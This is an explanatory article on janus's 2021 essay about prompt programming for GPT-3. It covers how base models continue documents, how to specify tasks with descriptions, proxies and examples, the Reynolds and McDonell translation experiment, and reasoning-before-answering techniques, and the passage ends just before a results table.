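# "Methods of prompt programming": janus's 2021 essay on steering GPT-3

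## What the essay is and how it describes GPT-3

"Methods of prompt programming" is an essay about getting useful text out of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. The pseudonymous writer janus published it on the website generative.ink in 2021. Its central idea is that GPT-3 continues documents, so someone who wants a translation or a short story should write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with one. Prompt programming means writing this opening text, called the prompt, so that the model's likely continuation does the job one wants.

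janus wrote the essay as a repository of methods and observations that had proved useful in practice, at a time when almost nobody had written on the subject formally. They knew of one such publication, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell (2021), and they adapted the essay from its second half. Most other advice sat on blogs and social media.

### How a base model produces text

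GPT-3 in 2020 was what people now call a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token of human-written text, without later training as an assistant. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 51,000 of them. In training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This training is called self-supervised because the correct answers come from the text itself, so no one has to label it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way on hundreds of gigabytes of text.

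The model generates text using the same prediction. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it outputs a probability distribution P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A program draws one token from that distribution (this is called sampling), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Whatever the model has just written, including any mistakes, therefore becomes part of the document it is continuing, which matters a good deal for the rest of the essay.

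A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

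janus lists three conditions under which GPT-3 tended to repeat itself mindlessly: a low temperature, a short prompt, and a prompt unlike the training text. Their hypothesis is that repeating earlier text is always a slightly plausible continuation, and when the model has little else to go on, no other single token may be more likely. At temperature 0 the loop then never ends, since each repetition makes the next one likelier. janus proposes testing this by checking whether loops begin at points where the model spreads its probability thinly over the alternatives.

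Tokens also cause problems, because the model doesn't receive individual letters or digits as such. janus quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who found that GPT-3 solved anagrams better with a space between the letters. Matt Brockman tested thousands of examples and found that its arithmetic improved several-fold when the numbers had commas in them. Commas break a long number into short groups of digits, which the model receives as the same few tokens repeatedly. Formatting therefore partly explains some of GPT-3's apparent inability to reason.

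*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, focused on solving tasks. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model, training it further on examples of the task. OpenAI's researchers left the parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt as text. A 0-shot prompt contains no solved examples, though it may describe the task. A few-shot prompt contains several, such as French sentences with their English translations, followed by a French sentence for the model to translate. More examples gave better scores, and the 0-shot score was often less than half the score with many examples. The title of OpenAI's paper suggests that the model learns the task from those examples, which Reynolds and McDonell dispute with a translation experiment.

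### Where people learned to prompt

In 2020 people had two main ways to use GPT-3. OpenAI gave some users access to a test version of its API, which let them send text to the model, get continuations back, and adjust the sampling settings. Many others used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model narrates what happens. janus learned to use GPT-3 in AI Dungeon, and estimates that it took several weeks of play to be able to produce good fiction consistently.

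AI Dungeon was a poor way to judge GPT-3 because the game added text to the prompt behind the scenes, hid most of the settings, and used a version of the model that its developers had fine-tuned on adventure stories. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used it to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly.

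Prompting techniques spread as people copied one another. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a 2020 forum post, Zachary Robertson led GPT-3 through a question-and-answer dialogue about how to split up a list, intending to have it then implement the pieces it suggested. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid did something similar with mathematics problems in AI Dungeon. Reynolds and McDonell credit both, and say that work on prompting was too scattered for them to compile all of it.

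The essay's largest source was Gwern's "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", a long web page of poems, parodies and dialogues written by the model, with notes on how to get them. janus calls it by far the most comprehensive collection of prompt programming wisdom and urges anyone interested in the subject to read it. janus takes from Gwern the account of tokens and the point that some problems are too hard for the model to solve in a single step. Gwern was already using the phrase "prompt programming", and advised people to imagine that a human had already written the text they wanted, then ask how its first few sentences would sound.

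janus also takes over a maxim of Gwern's: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If GPT-3 fails, the prompt may be at fault, and another prompt may succeed. This was a fair warning to critics who tried one prompt and gave up. Taken strictly, though, it leaves no experiment that could ever count against the model. janus has a partial remedy. Where a task has a known correct answer, and the user can see the token probabilities, one can track the probability of that exact answer while changing the prompt. A rise from one in a thousand to one in fifty would hardly show up in a handful of samples, yet it would tell the user that the new wording helps. For a short story, which has no correct answer to track, the method is no use.

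### Why predicting text might require modelling people

Gwern's advice is practical, and janus tries to explain why it should work. Their argument begins with the training data. At every position in the training text, the right answer was whichever token came next in the original source. So the function that GPT-3 learned to approximate is whatever determined the next token when people wrote all those books, articles and internet comments. janus calls this the ground truth function and describes it, admitting that the description is hand-wavy, as the next token of a sequence given that humans wrote it. (A footnote adds that someone also had to publish the text, and allows for a little output from bots and from cats on keyboards.)

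Many people wrote the text GPT-3 was trained on, some of them centuries apart, and the only single rule that produced all of it is the one by which the entire physical world develops. janus suggests that this rule could be the function GPT-3 approximates, but then backs away from the idea because a good predictor can often ignore most of the process that generated its data.

Their example is a neural network that learns tic-tac-toe from records of human play. Human minds chose every move in those records, but nobody would expect the network to acquire a theory of mind, meaning a model of what other people believe and want. A much simpler function that refers only to the board is enough to describe the game. Perhaps language is similar, and text can be predicted without any reference to the people who wrote it.

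janus accepts half of the comparison. Predicting language is probably simpler than simulating the world that produced it; modelling microphysics, for example, would take enormous effort and barely improve the predictions. But tic-tac-toe is a closed game and language is not. People use language to refer to everything they can describe, and when they meet something they can't describe they invent new words. What comes next in a text therefore depends on what the text is about. To predict the next line of a conversation between two theoretical physicists, one needs some physics, and also some idea of what each speaker is trying to do. janus concludes that a system which predicts language "to arbitrary accuracy" must have a theory of minds and of the worlds in which those minds live. They see the same thought behind Alan Turing's choice of conversation as a test of intelligence, since a conversation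 can turn to any part of what a participant knows.

Predicting how a passage continues requires considering what its writer intended, and finding a prompt that will produce a certain continuation requires the same thinking in reverse. One has to consider what a given tone implies, what a phrase brings to mind, and what sort of person would write this. janus likens it to the art of persuasion. They do not expect an exact theory of it, but people have spent their lives learning how others respond to words, and much of that skill carries over to writing prompts.

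This is what janus means by an anthropomorphic approach to prompting, which they distinguish from anthropomorphizing the model. Gwern had written, more loosely, that it helps to anthropomorphize GPT-3. Janus instead has the user think about the imagined human writer of the document. The model differs from a person in ways that a user has to plan for. It behaves like a mixture of many possible authors, and it has trouble where a human writer would have paused to think silently between words. When a prompt looks nothing like the model's training text, the model may do things no human writer would, such as fall into a loop.

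The weak point of the argument is the phrase "to arbitrary accuracy". GPT-3 was nowhere near that limit; janus remarks that otherwise "the world would look very different by now". The conclusion doesn't follow for a less accurate model. A Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it, also predicts human language to some degree without a theory of anybody's mind. A model has to start representing people and situations somewhere between the Markov chain and the perfect predictor, but the argument doesn't establish where, or whether GPT-3 had reached that point. The tic-tac-toe example may weaken the argument further, because much ordinary text is formulaic enough for a shallow rule to predict the next word well.

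For evidence about GPT-3 itself, janus has to rely on its output, which includes grammatical sentences, apt cultural references, and coherent characters and physical scenes. This is reason to think GPT-3 had learned something like what the theory claims, but it doesn't show how much or how reliably. The prompting advice depends only on the weaker claim that GPT-3 responds to roughly the same cues in a text as a human reader would, which a user can check one prompt at a time.

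### The essay and the paper it came from

The essay shares much of its text with the paper, including long passages that match almost word for word and the misspelling "difficultly". Both explain what GPT-3 approximates, then how to specify a task, rule out unwanted continuations, and make the model reason in steps. Both also cover metaprompts, which are reusable openings that lead the model to write its own prompt. janus calls the paper "my paper" while correcting readers who thought it meant that 0-shot prompts are always better than few-shot ones.

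Where their wording of the theory differs, the essay is usually more careful than the paper. Reynolds and McDonell write that anything able to predict how language unfolds "necessarily encompasses" models of human behavior and the physical world. They add no qualification about accuracy, and this is too strong as a claim about every system that predicts language. The paper also omits the tic-tac-toe comparison, so it leaves the obvious objection unanswered.

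Only the paper includes measurements. Its first half reports the translation experiment, and its last section proposes changes to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Reynolds and McDonell had noticed that GPT-3's worst translations were often not translations, because the model had continued in French or printed a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. They recommend reporting scores both with and without such cases, so that researchers don't mistake a prompt's failure to convey the task for a model's inability to do it. They also suggest using language models as graders, because they had observed that GPT-3 was much better at recognizing a bizarre passage than at avoiding writing one. For abilities such as planning and deception, they suggest tests based on text games.

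janus dropped all of that and added two things. One is the debugging advice, on loops, tokens and the ways in which examples can mislead the model. The other is a long part on fiction and simulated worlds, which janus considered the most valuable use of GPT-3. The paper hardly touches on writing fiction, which had a paper to itself: in the same month Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, presented language models as "multiverse generators" for writing with a human partner.

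The paper dates from February 2021, and the essay was adapted from it later. janus logged one correction to the essay, on 18 November 2021. GPT-3 had been given the function f(x) = x·x and asked for f(f(3)), and its reasoning led to 27 instead of 81. janus at first accepted the reasoning, and they write in a footnote that nobody pointed out the error "until months later". The essay therefore most likely appeared between February and the autumn of 2021. The paper prints another GPT-3 derivation of the same wrong answer without comment. The error is small, but it suggests that nobody was checking these demonstrations very closely.

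janus's later essay "Simulators" appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large readership in AI safety. "Methods of prompt programming" reached that audience at second hand, through posts such as *link to language models are multiverse generators*, which recommends it among several pieces from janus's own blog.

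## Choosing a prompt that specifies one task

janus warns against picturing GPT-3 as one writer who reads the prompt and decides how to go on. The model's probabilities cover the ways in which any person might continue the text. An ambiguous prompt can therefore lead to continuations that contradict one another, as if several people had each made a different guess about what the document was. janus calls this a superposition of authors. OpenAI's researchers ran into it when they gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news article. The model often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. With three earlier news articles in front, it wrote articles reliably.

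The essay explains the idea in words, but it also fits in a formula:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(context | prompt) × P(text | context, prompt)

The sum runs over the contexts that the prompt might belong to, such as a tweet, a news report or a page of a language textbook. P(context | prompt) is the probability of each context given the prompt, and P(text | context, prompt) is the probability of a particular continuation in that context. The formula describes the model's output and doesn't imply that GPT-3 stores a list of contexts and adds up their probabilities.

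A prompt must therefore fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones. It is easy to forget to check the unwanted ones.

### Ruling out the other readings

The essay's example prompt is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence about the body as a transformer. A human reader would see at once what to do. According to janus, GPT-3 most often fails by writing another French sentence, since nothing in the prompt shows that the French passage is over.

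janus repairs this in steps. A new line after the sentence makes English more likely, but a French passage can run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" tells the reader to expect only one sentence. Quotation marks show where the French begins and ends, though the passage could still be a dialogue with several quoted parts. The final version puts "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on a new line after it. janus considers this the most reliable, because almost any document with that layout would continue in English.

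As an invented example, suppose that without the label "English:" the model gives a 40% probability that a translation comes next and a 60% probability that the French continues. If the label is 50 times more common in documents where a translation follows than in those where the French continues, adding it changes the odds from 40:60 to 2,000:60, and the probability of a translation rises to about 97%. The change in odds depends only on that ratio, so adding a word equally common in both kinds of document would leave the probability at 40%, even if the word seemed helpful to the person typing it.

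OpenAI's researchers measured something similar with a test in which GPT-3 has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that it should end after one more word, and without examples GPT-3 got 76.2% right. The researchers then rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank to fill in. With fifteen solved examples in this format, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, but with one example it got only 72.5%. The researchers suggest that the model needs several examples to recognize the pattern. janus explains the success of long lists of examples in much the same way. After many repetitions, almost any plausible document would repeat the pattern again, but after one it could easily continue differently.

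### Descriptions, characters and examples

janus describes three ways to specify a task, and says that good prompts often combine them.

A direct specification names or describes the task and contains no solved examples. janus borrows the word "signifier" from semiotics, the study of signs, for text that calls up something the model can already do without explaining how to do it. Signifiers can be combined, as in the essay's example of a Python comment describing a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. GPT-3 can already handle even numbers and sums separately, and here the even numbers become the input to the sum. The labels "French:" and "English:" are also a direct specification, although they never mention translation. The great advantage of direct specification is compactness, since "translate French to English" covers every possible French sentence.

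A proxy specification names a character or a familiar situation that implies the wanted behavior. A user who wants a moral question answered from a particular outlook can address it to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of spending paragraphs describing that outlook. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes. janus thinks that writing these demands into the prompt may well produce a comic dialogue in which the other speaker always finds the user wrong and becomes more and more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies all three qualities, and janus expects it to preserve them better as the text goes on, but reports no measurements for this. A proxy also brings in things the user didn't ask for, and janus notes that each of these famous figures comes with biases and with assumptions about what the question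 means.

A specification by demonstration gives solved examples of the task. The essay's example is translation into Roish, an invented language that adds "ro" to the end of every word. The prompt shows one English sentence with its Roish version, then a second English sentence and the label "Roish:". janus thinks this works because ordinary writing is full of patterns that repeat with different contents, and GPT-3 had learned to follow such patterns even in a contrived setting.

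It isn't always clear whether a prompt specifies a task directly or by proxy. Gwern had GPT-3 rewrite a passage about Jane Morland, an orphan whose great-aunt sends her to live with a clergyman. The prompt presents the new version as a high-fantasy parody by J.R.R. Tolkien. In GPT-3's version, Jane is born in the land of Shor and raised by an elderly dwarf-woman. janus considers the prompt a direct specification if the user wanted a passage Tolkien would have written, and a proxy if the user wanted high fantasy in general and Tolkien was a convenient way to get it.

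The prompt is the same in both cases, so GPT-3's probabilities are too. The distinction therefore can't help predict anything about the model, but it does help the person writing the prompt decide what would count as a fault. The first user wants Tolkien's personal mannerisms, while the second may have to get rid of them.

### How examples mislead

Examples can also cause problems, which janus sorts into four overlapping kinds. In semantic contamination, the model treats the contents of an example as relevant to the next case. GPT-3 processes the whole prompt as one document, so it may not treat the examples as separate. If a solved example mentions a woman named Claire, Claire may appear in the translation of an unrelated sentence.

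A model overfits when it picks up a pattern that happens to hold among the examples but isn't part of the task. janus ran into this when writing prompts to generate fake Google results. With real search results as examples, GPT-3 would put a Wikipedia page at the top even for searches unlikely to match a Wikipedia title. A prompt without examples produced more realistic variety, since the model had to rely on what it had learned about Google.

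Distraction is janus's term for examples drawing the model away from a description it would have followed better. Their evidence is a list-sorting task in which accuracy fell steadily as examples were added after the description. A forum commenter later reran the task with ten-item lists on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model, and got about 60% right with no examples and about 25% with 32. The commenter found no clear difference on Mixtral 8x7B, so the problem may be specific to some models.

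The last kind, contextual baggage, comes from the kinds of documents where examples usually appear. Sentences in tests and study guides tend to be bland, so a story that looks like an exercise may be bland too.

More examples, and more varied ones, usually help with contamination and overfitting. janus also suggests surrounding the examples with text that explains, for instance, that each is a separate case and that they don't represent the full range. If the problem is baggage, the surrounding text can be a story.

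### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell tested how much examples matter by having two GPT-3 models translate from French into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Besides OpenAI's prompt format, they tried the plain "French:" and "English:" labels, which they call the simple colon format, and a sentence saying that a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates the phrase.

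| Prompt format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's format, scores reported by OpenAI | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

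On Curie, the larger model, the colon format scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's format scored 27.9 with ten. Adding one example lowered the colon format's score to 27.6, and ten examples only brought it back to 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the output and attributed the drop to contamination, because GPT-3 had treated the example as part of a continuing story.

When OpenAI tested GPT-3's translation without examples, its prompt was a question followed by "A:". When it gave examples, each was a sentence followed by an equals sign and the translation. Going from no examples to one therefore also changed the wording, which OpenAI doesn't discuss. Between those two prompts, the full-sized GPT-3's score on French to English rose from 21.2 to 33.7. One example can't teach a model French, so GPT-3 must already have been able to translate much better than its first score suggested.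 Whichever change made the difference, the original prompt had failed to convey the task. "A:" also appears on worksheets, which may be why GPT-3 sometimes answered with a row of underscores.

The experiment doesn't show that examples are unnecessary. It covers one pair of languages in one direction. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of Babbage and Curie, so Reynolds and McDonell inferred that they had 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On Babbage, the colon format without examples scored lower (23.5) than OpenAI's format with ten (25.1). OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples on the model that Reynolds and McDonell matched with Curie, higher than any score the two achieved.

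API limits kept them from testing 64 examples themselves. When they reran OpenAI's format with one example, the scores were 7 to 10 points below OpenAI's figures, perhaps because the API had changed, so the two sets of scores aren't really comparable. They predicted that prompts with no examples would score about as well as prompts with 64 if one excluded the cases where GPT-3 hadn't attempted a translation. They didn't run that analysis, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

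According to janus, prompts with examples are sometimes better than 0-shot prompts. The essay recommends examples when a task needs an unusual format, when it is easier to show than to describe, or when very instructive examples are available. Examples work especially well for tasks that resemble a single function, with one kind of input and one kind of output, because they give close control over the form of the answer.

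### Do examples teach the task?

Reynolds and McDonell explain their results by task location, the idea that examples mainly show the model which of the tasks it has already learned it should perform. OpenAI's researchers had left open the possibility that GPT-3 learns artificial tasks, such as unscrambling words, from the prompt, though they thought it must have learned translation during training.

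*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) summarizes early tests in which Min and colleagues (2022), Pan and colleagues (2023) and others altered the examples given to models. They replaced meaningful labels such as "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "0", or scrambled which label went with which text. The models still did better than one would expect if they had depended on correct examples. Pan and colleagues divided the effect of examples into task recognition, which means working out which labels are possible answers, and task learning, which means working out which label belongs to which text.

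Yang and colleagues looked for these two parts inside the network. They studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, mainly in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their tests used seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt. Removing the 3% of heads most involved in recognition cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the 3% most involved in learning lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%. They also copied the output of the recognition heads from prompts with examples into prompts without any, which alone raised accuracy to roughly the level reached with examples.

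For classification, then, models failed without examples mostly because they didn't recognize what sort of answer to give, which is close to what Reynolds and McDonell supposed. The learning heads mattered more when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. But "learning" here needn't mean acquiring a new ability, since matching "I hate this movie" with "negative" relies on meanings the model had already learned.

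Later work on translation also fits task location. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) found that corrupting the original sentences in the example translations had surprisingly little effect, while corrupting the translations could drastically lower the quality of the output. Apparently the examples mostly showed what the output should look like. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023), Garcia, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on text in several languages without any paired translations. Given five good examples, it outperformed the best system in a 2021 competition for translating news from English to Chinese. Five sentence pairs can't contain much Chinese, so the ability must have come from training, but the well-chosen examples evidently still helped.

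By 2026 the idea had become a common explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples as activating the right part of the knowledge in the model's parameters. Theorists often express it with Bayes' rule:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × … × P(example N | task)

The reasoning is the same as in the calculation about the label "English:", with tasks in place of contexts. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that, under this account, the probability of the wrong tasks shrinks exponentially as the number of examples N grows, at a rate that depends on the wrong task hardest to distinguish from the right one. Repeating the same instruction next to every example adds no evidence. Under some extra assumptions, enough examples can outweigh an instruction that the model misreads, such as "revert" from a speaker of Indian English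 who means "reply". These theorems are about an ideal predictor, with an error term for the distance between it and a real model. They work out what task location would imply but don't establish that GPT-3 worked this way.

The formula also implies that no number of examples can raise the probability of a task that starts at zero. Tong and colleagues suggest that a model can still carry out such a task if someone breaks it into steps it can already do, although errors add up from one to the next. Roish might be a small case of this, since no one had written in it before, but adding an ending to a word is familiar.

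OpenAI's word puzzles are harder to classify. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word from letters with punctuation and spaces scattered between them. It solved 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt, because such puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text. But they used the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word, for five kinds of puzzle, so the examples may have taught GPT-3 a new skill or only shown which kind of scrambling to undo. Examples couldn't supply every missing ability, since GPT-3 solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles with words spelled backwards even when given a hundred.

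Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, provide better evidence for learning. They made up 48 rules that sort items by attributes with the values low, medium and high, for example by requiring two attributes to have certain values at once. They gave four chat models 100 or 200 sorted items, enough to identify each rule uniquely. The models often sorted new items accurately but did poorly when asked to state the rule, typically adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many values. It is hard to see how a model could have located these rules among the tasks it knew from training. Stretching task location to include locating a general skill of finding rules in data would make it cover almost anything a person would call learning. The errors also resemble the overfitting janus describes, since a model can do well on new cases with a rule that isn't quite the intended one.

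### Asking for an expert

There is less evidence about proxies. Much of the later advice on prompting is to use a simple version of the technique, telling a chat model that it is an expert. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports on research in which such personas improved tone and writing quality but lowered factual accuracy. Both effects were largest in the models that developers had optimized most for following instructions. The publication recommends neutral prompts for fact-checking, statistics and tasks that depend on logic.

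The mixture of authors explains part of this, because naming an expert makes expert-sounding text more likely, and a wrong answer can sound expert too. It doesn't explain why accuracy would fall below that of a neutral prompt. In the translation experiment, the masterful translator prompt scored higher than the plain labels on Babbage (26.5 against 23.5) and slightly lower on Curie (32.9 against 33.3). The two prompts also differ in layout, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the word "masterful".

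Chat models have been further trained as assistants, so they follow "you are an expert" as an instruction. With a base model, janus would instead write a document in which the expert is about to speak. The results on personas therefore apply only indirectly to the essay, but they are a good reason not to expect a proxy to make answers more accurate. In most of janus's own examples, the user wants a change of manner, such as Gandhi's outlook or a teacher's patience, rather than greater accuracy.

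## Getting GPT-3 to reason before it answers

GPT-3 could give a wrong answer even when the prompt made the task clear. It seemed to know a great deal when it wrote at length, but it did much worse on questions with one correct answer. On some sections of a large multiple-choice test, it barely beat random guessing. janus suspects this was partly because the format of such tests requires the model to answer in the first token it writes.

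### Why writing out the steps might help

GPT-3 produces each token by passing the text once through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the one below. This limits how many steps can build on one another before the token comes out, and a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. A person answering the same question would work through it first, in their head or on scratch paper, and janus argues that demanding an immediate answer denies the model the chance to do anything similar.

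If GPT-3 writes out some reasoning before it answers, it makes another pass through its layers for each new token. Each pass can also use the text so far, which serves as working memory. GPT-3 may then be able to solve a problem in steps that it couldn't solve in one pass.

This works only if each piece of reasoning is easier than the whole problem. GPT-3 had memorized single-digit arithmetic, for example, but not five-digit arithmetic. janus lists five things a piece of reasoning might do: solve a smaller problem, propose a solution that may be wrong, check a solution, state something the question only implies, or keep track of progress through a procedure.

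Finding the square root of 1,764 can involve all five. Since 40 × 40 is 1,600 and 50 × 50 is 2,500, the root is between 40 and 50, which follows from the question but isn't written in it. Because 1,764 ends in 4, the only possible whole numbers are 42 and 48. Checking 42 takes one multiplication, which can be split into 42 × 40 = 1,680 and 42 × 2 = 84, and these add up to 1,764. A sentence like "now check the first candidate" adds no mathematics, but it makes a useful next sentence more likely.

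Splitting a problem into steps also gives the model more chances to go wrong. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. With 80% accuracy per step, the chance of getting all ten right falls to about 11%, and the model might do better by answering immediately.

Later results are consistent with this. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems with the working written out before each answer. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT models and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, compared with examples that contained only answers. On problems that needed a single step, it made little difference or lowered scores. Only models with around 100 billion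 parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when answering directly.

Wei and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of extra computation from that of the reasoning's content. They had two large models write dots before answering, one for each character in the equation that solved the problem. The models did about as well as when they answered directly. So extra passes alone weren't enough, and the working-memory part of janus's argument holds up better than the part about computation. This wasn't a very strong test, though, because so few dots add few passes, and training on ordinary text does little to teach a model to calculate while writing dots.

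### Why the answer has to come last

In ordinary writing, an explanation that follows an answer usually defends it. A model that has just written "the answer is D" will therefore probably continue with reasons for D, even if D is wrong. janus calls this rationalization, and quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on how looking for evidence to support a chosen conclusion differs from reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. janus recommends phrases that delay the answer, such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices".

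When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning to after the answer, the models again scored about the same as with no reasoning. The reasoning steps therefore do more than activate relevant knowledge. But the experiment doesn't test rationalization, because text that comes after an answer can't change that answer, however fair the reasoning is.

A program that scores thousands of answers has to find each one in a predictable place, but when GPT-3 reasons first, it may drift off topic or never reach an answer. janus solves this by stopping the model, inserting "Thus, the correct answer is" and letting it finish the sentence.

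To decide when to do this, janus proposes counterfactual parsing. After each new token, a program calculates how likely the phrase would be to come next, without adding it to the text. If the phrase consists of the tokens w₁ to wₘ, the calculation is:

P(phrase | text) = P(w₁ | text) × P(w₂ | text, w₁) × … × P(wₘ | text, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

The probability of a concluding phrase should be low in the middle of a calculation and rise when a human writer would be ready to conclude. The program inserts the phrase where its probability peaks. Reynolds and McDonell used this method for the examples in their paper.

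A program can't recognize a peak until the probability has started to fall, so it has to let the model write past the peak and then go back. The peak also marks where a conclusion would sound natural, which may be too early if the reasoning is hasty.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method, letting the model finish its reasoning and then adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". On arithmetic problems, the model sometimes reached the right answer but kept going and ended up with a wrong one, so the stopping point matters.

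### Metaprompts and the Expert Generator

janus considers the time it takes to design a prompt for each type of task the greatest limitation of prompt programming. Early demonstrations of GPT-3 working in steps also needed a person to guide it. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list by having one copy of the model pick out the first item while another kept a running total. But Robertson wrote the questions, and asked again when the model twice gave something that wasn't an answer.

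A metaprompt is meant to have the model do this work by writing its own instructions for whatever question the user adds. It can be as short as "This problem asks us to", which makes the model restate the problem and can easily lead to an explanation of how to solve it. Gwern used the term more narrowly, for a prompt that explicitly asks for prompts.

janus demonstrates four metaprompts. Two are single phrases: "To solve this problem," and "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The third is a template for multiple-choice questions, which announces that each option will get its own analysis and leaves gaps for GPT-3 to fill.

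The Expert Generator is a short story that also has gaps for GPT-3 to fill. The narrator enters a question into a machine that can simulate any expert, living, dead or fictional. GPT-3 completes a sentence about what sort of expert the question needs and then supplies a name, and the narrator asks that person the question. This is a proxy specification in which GPT-3 supplies the proxy. Describing the expert before naming one is also a small case of reasoning before answering.

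janus tried the metaprompts on a function, an analogy from the SAT (an American college admissions test) and the question of why the sky is blue. Seven of the trials had a known answer, and GPT-3 got two of them right.

| Metaprompt | f(f(3)) | SAT analogy | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To solve this problem," | Wrong | Right | Not tried |
| "…splitting it into steps." | Wrong | Wrong | Not tried |
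| Multiple-choice template | Not tried | Wrong | Not tried |
| Expert Generator | No answer | Not tried | Right |

janus also asked how humankind should make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, which has no agreed answer. The Expert Generator picked Elon Musk, who recommended merging with it. When Reynolds and McDonell ran the same question, the machine picked Musk again, and GPT-3 had the narrator express surprise that the expert was a businessman.

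Neither success is good evidence that metaprompts improve reasoning. The answer to the sky question is a well-known fact, which the simulated Carl Sagan supplied. After testing many similar prompts, janus suspected that the analogy prompt worked only because the correct option came first. janus also doesn't show how GPT-3 answered the same questions without a metaprompt, so the results have no baseline.

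With both single-phrase metaprompts, GPT-3 answered 27 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x. The correct answer is 81. After "To solve this problem," it correctly wrote that f(f(x)) equals f(x)·f(x), but then expanded this to x·x·x instead of x·x·x·x, which gives 3³ rather than 3⁴.

When the prompt included the phrase about splitting the problem into steps, GPT-3 gave 27 in its first line. Its next line correctly stated that f(3) is 9, which should have led to 81, but then repeated 27. This looks like a small case of the rationalization janus warns about, though janus doesn't point it out. In a footnote, janus says they had accepted the 27, and adds that GPT-3's mistakes tend to resemble those of students who aren't very good at math. Such mistakes are easy to miss if you only read through the reasoning.

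The Expert Generator produced John von Neumann as the expert for this question. In GPT-3's story, he repeatedly stared at the narrator in silence and never answered. A character can plausibly do that, so putting a question in a story gives the model new ways to leave it unanswered.

The SAT question asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". A braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience, so the answer is the first option, "fledgling" and "experience". With the multiple-choice template, GPT-3 identified the words in that option as opposites and rejected it for that reason, even though "braggart" and "modesty" are opposites too.

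With the splitting phrase, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan and explained the words reasonably well, but it kept writing that each pair consisted of two nouns. It then rejected four options in a row, including the pair "fledgling" and "experience", each time writing that one word was not the opposite of the other. That left "invalid" and "malady". janus thinks the repetition left almost no chance that GPT-3 would break the pattern and call a pair opposites.

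Low temperature may well have contributed to the loop. janus lists it among the conditions associated with such loops, and Reynolds and McDonell, who print the beginning of the same answer, generated it at temperature 0. janus suggests asking about each option in a separate prompt, so that one answer can't set the pattern for the next, and reports some success with this. OpenAI's API also had a setting that penalized repeated tokens, but janus hadn't found it much help.

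### Measuring the phrase

Kojima and colleagues tested the splitting phrase and fifteen others on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. Their main model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. These are some of the results:

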